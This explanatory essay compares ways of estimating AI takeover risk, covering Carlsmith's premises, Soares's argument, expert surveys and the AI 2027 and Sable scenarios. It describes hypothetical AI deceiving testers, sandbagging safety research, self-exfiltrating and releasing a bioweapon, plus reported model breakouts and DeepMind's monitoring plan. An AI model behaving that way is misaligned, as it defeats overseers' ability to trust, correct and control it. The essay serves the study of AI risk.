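*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a much-discussed estimate of how likely AI takeover is. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability that six statements about such systems would all be true by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the statements above it are true.

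| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
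| This power-seeking permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third and fifth premises his lowest probabilities for different reasons. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance unless a system deceived its testers, and he wasn't sure how common such deception would be. On the fifth, he thought there was a very big difference between $1 trillion in damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) and the disempowerment of everyone, and that people would have a chance to respond in between.

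In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. The total is so sensitive to those figures that modest increases can double it. For example, probabilities of 80%, 85%, 50%, 70%, 45% and 95% multiply to about 10%, and none is more than 15 percentage points above his original figure. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

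He also considered the 5% a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. Someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. A system might also seek power without having all three properties he listed. He would have added a percentage point or two for these cases.

That adjustment still leaves out every catastrophe that doesn't center on misaligned power-seeking, including AI that gives dangerous power to the wrong people and misalignment that causes harm in other ways. Carlsmith excluded these deliberately, so he estimates the first number, the chance of a takeover, but not its share of the total.

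### Soares counts what must go right

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that several conditions must all hold, so the scenario can't be more probable than the least probable of them. A disjunctive risk needs only one of several conditions, so it is at least as probable as the most probable of them. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%. He wrote the post partly because people kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to hit a narrow target of catastrophe, whereas he thinks survival is the narrow target.

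His list of things that must go right has three parts. World conditions have to allow someone to use AI to make things safe, and at least one leading organization has to have enough time. Researchers have to solve alignment, which means noticing every lethal problem early enough to fix it and doing much of the work before they have a powerful system to study. The first organization to build such a system has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking.

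The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, but applied to the conditions for survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose survival needed ten independent things to go right and each had an 80% chance. The chance of all ten going right would be 11%, so a person could be fairly optimistic about each one and still expect disaster.

Soares acknowledged that these problems are not independent, because a civilization able to solve one is more likely to be able to solve the others. He concluded that listing more problems could never lower the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

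An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is very competent, in which case each of the ten things has a 99% chance of going right, and a 90% chance that it isn't, in which case each has a 50% chance. On average, each thing then has about a 55% chance of going right. Multiplying the ten 55% chances together gives about a 0.25% chance of survival, but the correct answer is about 9%, nearly all of it from the case in which humanity is competent. Soares's estimate therefore depends much less on the length of his list than on his low opinion of humanity's competence. His main evidence for that opinion is the US government's response to Covid.

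A commenter on the post, titotal, pointed out that the list also relies on an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat everyone. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that humans are bad enough at science and mathematics for AI to surpass them easily, as it did in Go. That may be right, but Carlsmith gave a 40% chance to a similar step, the escalation from great damage to total disempowerment. If Soares's list had included the missing premise at 40%, his total could not have stayed above 90%.

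Much of the disagreement comes from what each author treats as the default. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report complained that it biases readers toward low estimates by asking how a catastrophe could happen instead of how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Starting from Soares's question may well bias readers toward high estimates.

Real risks mix conjunctive and disjunctive structures. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes a disaster that might happen if conditions A and B both hold, or if C holds alone. A single argument can also mix them. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues step by step, but treats one step as disjunctive. In that step, AI quickly outperforms humans at science, and any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, might be enough for it to do so.

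### When the paths overlap

Suppose there are five paths to catastrophe and each has a 3% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

If the paths overlap completely, so that whenever one happens they all do, the total is only 3%. This could be because all five paths describe the same event, or because one cause always triggers all of them.

In practice the paths are probably only partly dependent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a reckless race between AI companies, which would raise the chance of each path from 1% to 21%. Each path still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now about 11%.

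| How the five paths are related | Chance of catastrophe | Chance after blocking one path |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14.1% | 11.5% |
| More likely together because of a race | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Completely overlapping | 3% | 3% |

Blocking any one path helps a little in the first two cases. It doesn't help at all in the third, because the other four paths still happen. Preventing the race would lower the total in the second case from 11.3% to 4.9%, but a scenario about one path would not show the value of this remedy unless it included the race.

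One failure can also lead directly to another, as cheating led to deception in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. But one path can also make another less likely. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories would be a catastrophe, but it would reduce the chance of a takeover for some time.

Lists of arguments are especially easy to mistake for lists of independent risks. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, includes one argument that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, another that a more capable "species" tends to dominate others, and a third that people will hand most decisions to more competent machines. AI Impacts warns that its arguments often do not describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Some describe the same catastrophe using different concepts. Someone who gave each of the ten arguments a 3% chance and combined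 them as if they were independent would get 26%, counting part of the same danger several times.

### Vivid stories and long arguments

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less probable, since that detail must also be true, but it often makes the story more convincing. The claim that AI causes a catastrophe covers every way this could happen. Readers may still think it more likely that a model causes one by deceiving its raters, copying itself to a foreign server and ordering the parts for an engineered virus, because they can picture each step. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. If a story has five details that each have an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the whole story has a 33% chance, even though no single detail sounds doubtful.

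This is one reason to be wary of a canonical scenario, and Carlsmith had the same worry about his own. His general picture seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go," and he had a sense that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Sotala's alternatives to the parts of the takeover story partly address this worry, because they show which details can change without removing the danger. Cotra's story about Alex also loses little if the company releases the copies of Alex in stages. The DeepMind reviewers thought that releasing them all at once might be an unnecessary detail.

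Splitting an argument into many steps can cause the opposite error. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each additional step tends to lower the final probability whether or not it adds real doubt. Someone who divided an almost certain event into ten steps and gave each a 90% chance would get a result of 35%. The *Threat Model Literature Review* listed this as a possible weakness of Carlsmith's report, since few people are calibrated well enough to assign a probability close to 100%.

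Carlsmith described a second bias, which is harder to correct. Each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and people find that hard to imagine fully. To estimate the fourth premise, a person has to picture a world that already has powerful planning systems, strong reasons to use them and no easy way to make them safe. Someone who instead pictures the present world with one change will probably give too low a number. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy."

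As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it in terms of things going well and got a matching result. This is mildly reassuring at best, because he made all the estimates himself and already knew his first answer. He acknowledged that he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

Using fewer steps is not automatically better. Some events require many things to happen, and a single question such as "Will AI take over?" involves just as many conditions without stating them. A step is worth listing separately if it could plausibly fail when the others succeed. Otherwise, it belongs with one of them.

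### Is the deception story too detailed?

The same problem came up in the discussion under DeepMind's 2022 account of its consensus threat model, in which a system with unintended goals seeks power and deceives people to get it. A critic was surprised that researchers considered this the most probable failure. Training on human feedback already rewards a model for misleading its raters, so the critic saw no need to assume that the model also plans to gain power through deception. The most typical cases of specification gaming seemed to lead instead to Christiano's slow story, in which AI systems achieve what people can measure at the expense of what people want. The critic argued that this story should get more probability because it could end in disaster with fewer assumptions.

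One of the review's authors, speaking personally, replied that the least conjunctive story is "doom happens," which is useless. Researchers have to add details to find solutions, and a good detail should capture a lot of the probability and also suggest where to intervene. The author thought explicit deception did both. They guessed that existential catastrophe from misaligned AI was 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not, or about 95% of the total. If a system is explicitly deceiving people, it must in some sense know that it is doing something they don't want. Researchers could then look for ways to extract that knowledge, a more manageable task than teaching a machine all of human values.

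The critic's argument works only if the simpler story has fewer requirements or more probable ones. Dropping the word "deceptive" from a story makes it broader and so at least as probable. But Christiano's slow story is a different story with its own requirements. Society has to hand over most decisions, fail to notice or agree that things are going wrong, and become unable to reverse course. Counting requirements doesn't settle which story is more likely, because two requirements with a 90% chance each are more likely to both hold than one with a 50% chance is to hold alone.

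Another participant asked whether deception without a plan would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. A language model that tried to deceive everyone it met would fool some people, but not for any larger aim. The critic answered that competition could take the place of a plan. If companies use AI for most economic work, systems that deceive people in ways that gain power will tend to earn more, and companies will keep using them, whether or not any system intends the result. The participant accepted that specification gaming could then lead to existential catastrophe under the wrong social conditions.

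The critic also suggested that an AI system could deceive people without any thought about deceiving them. People often mislead others by first misleading themselves, and training could similarly give a system habits of thought that make its actions look good. The author still expected the system to compute some reason for choosing the deceptive action, which researchers could reasonably hope to find.

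Claude Mythos 5's behavior in the UK AI Security Institute's test partly supports each of them. Its convenient reasoning about the target was much closer to self-deception than to a schemer's secret plan, as the critic predicted. Yet it usually acknowledged the harm once researchers had clarified the facts and asked it directly, so they could get at what it knew. The test doesn't show whether that would work on a more capable system with something to hide.

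The author said they would change their mind if much of the risk from misaligned AI would remain after researchers learned to prevent every catastrophe that involves explicit deception. They believed that little would remain, which would make the deception story a good choice of focus. If other failures would still cause a catastrophe later, solving deception would only delay it. The odds of 20 to 1 were a guess, and the author gave no calculation for them.

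### The 2020 survey of scenarios

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 people working on AI safety or governance, most of them at leading organizations in the field, and 75 replied. The three researchers asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been responsible.

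Two of the scenarios were takeovers. In one, a single hostile system quickly became capable of dominating the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the other, many systems that had been accidentally trained to seek influence failed together, as in Christiano's more violent story. The remaining three were Christiano's slow story about measurable goals, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. There was also an option for "other scenarios."

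Respondents did not rate any of the five scenarios as clearly more likely than the other four. The median estimate for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" received the highest estimates, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

These means suggest that the two takeover scenarios together received roughly a third of the total (30% to 36%). Their share rises to about two thirds if one counts only the three scenarios that start with AI systems pursuing unwanted goals, leaving out war, misuse and "other." So for these researchers, takeover was a poor representative of AI risk in general but a fairly good one of the technical risks described in the survey. The survey's rules slightly favor takeover, because respondents had to exclude from the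 slow story any case in which one of the takeovers also happened.

Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the averages were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. For the single-system takeover, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents were also unsure of their own estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about the odds for a fair die).

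Of the researchers who replied, 69% had lowered their estimate for the classic scenario of a single-system takeover since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett thought this might mean only that people had come to expect something else to happen first. They noted that almost all of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

The survey is now mainly a historical record. The respondents had never seen an AI agent break into a company's systems or weaken its own monitoring. They also worked in a small community that had read the same few scenarios, and 60 of the people contacted did not reply. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

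### What newer surveys ask

Later surveys included many more people, but their questions were mostly different. The best known is a series by AI Impacts, in which researchers estimate the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question doesn't distinguish between routes to that outcome, so the answers estimate only the total risk across all of them.

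In the latest round, the mean answer was about 18% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The round ran in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. AI Impacts analyzed answers from 1,580 researchers who had published at leading venues. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and people at the companies building the most advanced systems were probably underrepresented.

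Researchers also answered a separate set of questions about how much concern particular scenarios over the next 30 years deserved. The table gives the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for each scenario.

| Scenario | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, authoritarian governments control their populations, or inequality grows | 69–72% |
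| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Concern combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, and perhaps with how soon it will happen, so this finding does not show that researchers consider misaligned AI a small part of existential risk. False information is already spreading and hardly anyone doubts that it will continue, but it would not usually kill anyone or end human control. Someone could find it more worrying than misaligned AI over 30 years and still expect that any existential catastrophe would come from a machine with the wrong goals. The same caution applies to a study that Portfolio also mentions, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern.

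Critics object to the attention the extinction question gets. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the view that speculative scenarios distract people from present harms such as discrimination and violations of privacy. This objection is about priorities, and researchers who share it could still disagree completely about how a catastrophe would happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, comes closer to comparing paths to harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI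 introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transportation accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

These look more like the earlier blackout example than a takeover. But the threshold is low enough that a bad train crash could meet it, and the most common cause of accidents that kill 50 people may not be the most likely cause of extinction.

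The institute also asked about a much larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The question counts deaths, so it would include a nuclear war that AI helped to start but exclude a takeover in which nearly everyone survived. In their written explanations, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw the main dangers outside AI as separate. This disagreement over whether other risks depend on AI affects how much of the total risk they attribute to it. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two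 thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI.

Rating many risks one at a time produces more alarming figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over five years. The experts judged that if society carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The five risks they expected to be most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

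If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave no more than a 25% chance by 2031, even though their threshold for deaths was far lower. The two groups were different, so their estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but the gap suggests that the 24 risks overlap a great deal, that people give higher numbers when they consider dangers one by one, or both. For instance, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" could easily describe the same attack.

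The news site Cybernews ran a much smaller survey in October 2026, with 103 respondents. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most of them saw the main risks in how people use AI and in its effects on society, but 30% found it very plausible, and 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. The percentages are imprecise because the sample is so small, but respondents evidently did not treat the two kinds of danger as alternatives.

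The most lopsided support for loss of control comes from AI models. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question about existential risk (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the same share of human researchers in 2023. Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely primary cause from four options. At their default settings, the models chose loss of control in 88% of answers, competition between developers or countries in 10%, accidents within organizations in 1%, and malicious use almost never.

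The 88% is how often the models chose loss of control, not the share of the risk they assign to it. A model that attributed 40% of the risk to loss of control and 20% to each of the other causes would choose it every time. The option was also broad, covering flawed objectives and goals that drift as well as deception and power-seeking.

These are also not 241 independent opinions. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates of the risk, which simply averaging what people have written doesn't explain, though price is only a rough guide to ability. The models' choices of cause are better evidence of which story dominates writing about AI than of which is most likely to come true. Someone who asks a chatbot how AI might end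 humanity will probably get that story, with little sign of how evenly researchers spread their estimates across scenarios in 2020.

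## Using one scenario to explain and forecast AI risk

A scenario can be useful even if it isn't the most likely route to catastrophe. People who hear that AI might take over usually ask how it would happen, and general arguments about goals and incentives don't explain this. A scenario's writer has to decide who builds the system, what goals it has and why nobody switches it off, so readers can say which of those decisions they doubt.

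Two stories about AI takeover reached large audiences in 2025. *AI 2027*, published in April, is an attempt to predict events. The story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September book by Yudkowsky and Soares, illustrates an argument that they think holds whatever the details.

### The plot and two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onward. It was written by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group drafted one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. It used trends in computing power and test scores, comments from over 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises in which participants simulated the arrival of human-level AI.

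In the story, OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. China steals one of its models in February 2027, which tightens the race. By September, a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and the trainers could check its honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 secretly does poor work on the safety research that might expose it, and plans to build a successor that serves its own goals.

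An older model then detects that Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been failing on purpose. This is suspicious but does not prove sabotage, and China is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, described both endings to Daniel Filan (2026) in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. The AI designs its own successors, gains the government's trust and directs a huge expansion of robot factories. The United States and China agree to run a shared AI that combines the aims of their two systems, without knowing that both systems are misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company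 spends a few months switching to a safer design, which works, and people keep control.

The authors considered the race ending more likely. They added the other ending partly because they wanted to know what success would look like, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem too confident. They tried for a while to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find international politics that seemed realistic and allowed enough time. That problem is easy to miss in an abstract claim that people would slow down if they saw danger.

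A few writers' failure to imagine a solution is weak evidence that none exists, and the same group has since described one. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree on a deal, with verification, that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, as wanting the change to take perhaps a decade or more rather than one year.

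### What the authors claimed for it

*AI 2027* is its authors' best guess at one of many possible futures. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they did not mean either ending as a recommendation. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project had much less confidence in some parts of its scenario than in others. Its predictions through 2026 mostly extended existing trends. The group's *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to robust. Its tabletop exercises start from that point and end very differently. The AI follows human intentions in some but not in others, and a few have led to a third world war.

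Lifland told Filan that the specific goals *AI 2027* gives its AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The story's most shocking event is the AI killing everyone. Lifland puts the chance of this at less than 50% even if a misaligned AI did take over, because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. Many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved this problem. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Such an event is unlikely in any given month, but the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%. A story without any would therefore probably be wrong, so writers have to include some surprises, knowing that each particular one will probably be wrong too.

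### How the predictions compare with events

Because the scenario contains dates and numbers, people can check it. They can see whether events are still roughly following the path it described, then estimate how fast events are moving along that path. At 65% of the predicted speed, for example, something the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take about 32 months.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress in the first year was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By August 2026 there was more data, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the same group, put the pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The table shows some of the individual results.

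| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| Leading US company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| China begins merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

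The overall figure depends on how one combines the predictions. A simple average of the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. AI Futures Project got the lower figure by averaging by category, so that computing power would not dominate. The August update says the group's biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase.

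The rest of the scenario depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, because that speed-up produces superintelligence within a year. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that the actual speed-up was far behind the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had mostly revised their estimate of the initial speed-up, and had changed their view of how quickly it was growing less.

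Progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted but faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting that agents would do well at coding and research but struggle to win over consumers.

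This is a good record on the speed of AI progress but not much evidence about takeover, because almost everything the authors have graded comes before the committee's decision. Their passage on how companies train models to be honest and harmless was accurate, but they admit it was easy to get right because it was already true when they published. The grades so far would be the same if AI advanced on schedule and then never sought power.

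The misbehavior people saw in 2026 also differed from the scenario's. OpenAI's models broke out in the Hugging Face attack, whereas Agent-4 never tries to break out because it gains more by seeming trustworthy. The scenario's chapters on 2026 treat security mainly as keeping out spies and criminals, and assume that by mid-2026 the leading company can stop insiders and major criminal groups. The August update expresses doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached that level of security, since they aren't yet secure against current AI agents.

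### Sable, the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company called Galvanic that trains a model called Sable. Sable secretly copies itself outside the company's control and acquires money and human helpers. It later releases an engineered disease, and people give AI more and more computing power to look for treatments. Eventually Sable becomes superintelligent and humanity dies out.

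The authors present this story as one way things could go, and expect real events to be different. They are confident only about the ending, just as an ordinary chess player facing Stockfish can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. The story makes their argument easier to picture but doesn't add evidence for it. It also can't have a forecasting record like that of *AI 2027*, because the authors never claimed that its details would come true.

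Reviewers judged the story's details anyway. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He took its warning seriously but found the story needlessly dramatic, partly because a new technique suddenly makes Sable much more capable. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the book relies on a sudden jump in ability without properly defending it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the central argument doesn't depend on such a jump.

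Harms seems right that a system could become dangerously capable either overnight or over several years. But the speed affects how many warnings people get, so Collier's complaint is about more than the plot. The dispute also shows a weakness of using a story this way. Readers will reasonably assume that the argument depends on the events in it.

### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, uses a method that fixes fewer details, which he calls *nearcasting*. Forecasters answer questions about very powerful AI by assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, so they don't have to guess what governments or safety research will be like in several decades. They begin with the easiest case to picture, then ask how their answer would change if the assumption were wrong.

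He applies it in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. The story begins with customer-service systems that give false information or refuse to answer reasonable questions. Companies train them to stop, and the problems become rarer. Later, more capable systems invent data to make their research look successful, or steal money when told to earn it. The companies respond with the same kind of training, and again they find fewer incidents.

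In Karnofsky's story, one employee takes the falling numbers as proof of safety, while another points out that the systems may have learned to avoid getting caught. METR has raised the same possibility about low rates of cheating in real models. Nobody in the story can settle the question, competitors are close behind, and the company keeps deploying its systems until they can defeat humanity.

Karnofsky says the details of the story are very unlikely to match the future. He uses it to illustrate pressures that could also exist in other versions, such as the pressure to accept a fix because it makes the visible problem go away.

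| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One sequence of events up to October 2027 | Whether the company slows down, and what follows |
| The group's tabletop exercises | The situation in April 2027 | What the participants do, and whether the AI is misaligned |
| Nearcasting | Very powerful AI arrives in a world like today's | Everything else, which the forecaster can change part by part |

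Nearcasting is less suited to slow failures. In the supermarket example, the country becomes dependent on AI over nine years, and a forecaster who assumes a world much like today's leaves out most of that process. A second nearcast could start from year 6, when the country can no longer safely switch the systems off, but the forecaster would first have to suspect that the country might reach that point.

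### Mistaking the story for the risk

Many readers took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction about one year. The Croatian news site tportal ran a headline asking whether the AI apocalypse is being postponed and saying that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027. In the scenario, people die in only one of the endings, and that happens in 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several such articles, including one in *The Guardian*, contain substantial errors.

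The authors are partly responsible. Lifland concedes that the title drew attention to the date. They also can't fully defend the scenario as only an illustration, because they said they were aiming for accuracy. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading it as both a forecast and speculative fiction. That is fair, but it leaves readers to work out which parts are which. Explanatory notes may not help much. Lifland recalls that journalists attributed his forecasts to Kokotajlo even though a label beside the graphs identified the forecasts as his.

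But the story got people to consider something they might otherwise have ignored. Rodriguez and Cox say millions read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Lifland thinks many readers were right to conclude that AI could advance quickly, and that people who enter AI safety through the scenario have a clearer idea of the threat.

A story also gives critics easy targets. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, and Lifland noticed that the strangest details are the most useful to opponents. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to tportal. Showing that an AI would be unlikely to use a biological weapon in 2030 would count against that ending, but not against the scenario's earlier forecast that people lose control around the end of 2027.

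Other details matter much more, such as the point in the story where models stop reasoning in English and start using internal signals that people can't read. AI Futures Project says that if the models that automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest, readable English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. An objection to that step is therefore an objection to the danger itself. Readers can judge any criticism of a scenario by changing the disputed detail and checking whether the ending still follows.

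Some readers did criticize the scenario in this useful way. Peter Johnson and titotal found faults in the model behind its dates, and the authors revised it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also changes two of the group's own assumptions. One change gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, which is closer to what happened. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that the team hoped to inspire many others to write scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared, despite a $2,500 reward for each. *AI 2027* may have become canonical partly because it had so little competition.

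The most serious drawback of relying on one scenario is that people may watch for the wrong warnings. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* describes a future in which AI systems don't deceive their overseers, so nobody finds strong evidence of deception. The systems do what people approve of, and society comes to depend on them. Then a war or pandemic sets off a cascade of failures like the one Christiano describes, while the overseers are busy with the emergency. Anyone guided only by the takeover story would have found the lack of deception reassuring.

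The post makes a similar point about two failures that look much more alike: a person using a model to carry out an attack, and a model causing the harm itself while imitating a hostile character. Small incidents of one kind might lead developers to fix only that kind. The post still advises people working on alignment to have a concrete scenario in mind so that they know what they are trying to prevent, and it addresses both concerns by describing several.

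### Evidence on how scenarios change beliefs

There is little experimental evidence on whether a scenario makes the danger feel more real than an abstract argument does. Lifland believes it does, but this is his impression of how people reacted. The readers of *AI 2027* chose to read it, and nobody gave a similar group the same arguments without the story.

The closest experiments used news headlines, which are much shorter than a full scenario. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to a total of 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is some evidence against the fear that one dramatic story crowds out every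 other worry, but it doesn't show whether a takeover story makes people overlook other routes to catastrophe.

How easily people can imagine a scenario may affect how likely they think it is. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A hostile machine is easier to picture than a gradual loss of influence, so asking people to imagine both could make the first seem more likely and the second less likely, whatever the real probabilities are.

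Researchers could test how a scenario affects people's judgments of AI risk by randomly assigning participants to read a takeover story, a story about gradual dependence, or the same arguments without a story. They could then ask every participant how likely each outcome is and which incidents from the same set they recognize as warnings.

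## Whether safeguards built for one scenario cover the others

A developer preparing for the takeover scenario would build defenses against an AI system that hides its goals and tries to gain power. Some of those defenses would also stop accidents that involve no deception. Others work only when the system is hiding something, so they would do little about a purchasing system that openly keeps a hospital's masks in the storeroom.

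### What defenses against an adversary also catch

The best argument for preparing for the worst case is in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which says that defenses strong enough to stop an adversary should also prevent harm from mistakes. An adversary deliberately looks for gaps in the defenses that a mistaken system would find only by accident.

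A safeguard built for one scenario can cover others, within limits. If an AI system has no way to delete a hospital's records, it can't delete them on purpose or by accident. But this guarantee covers only that harm and that system. Safeguards that block forbidden actions also can't prevent harm from a failure to act, or harm that many systems cause together without any of them taking a forbidden action.

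DeepMind's plan for misaligned systems has two lines of defense. The first is to train the system well, partly by having copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The second is to assume that training has failed and restrict the model's access and log and monitor its activity, as one would with an employee who might be a spy. Researchers test these safeguards by prompting or retraining a model to attack them.

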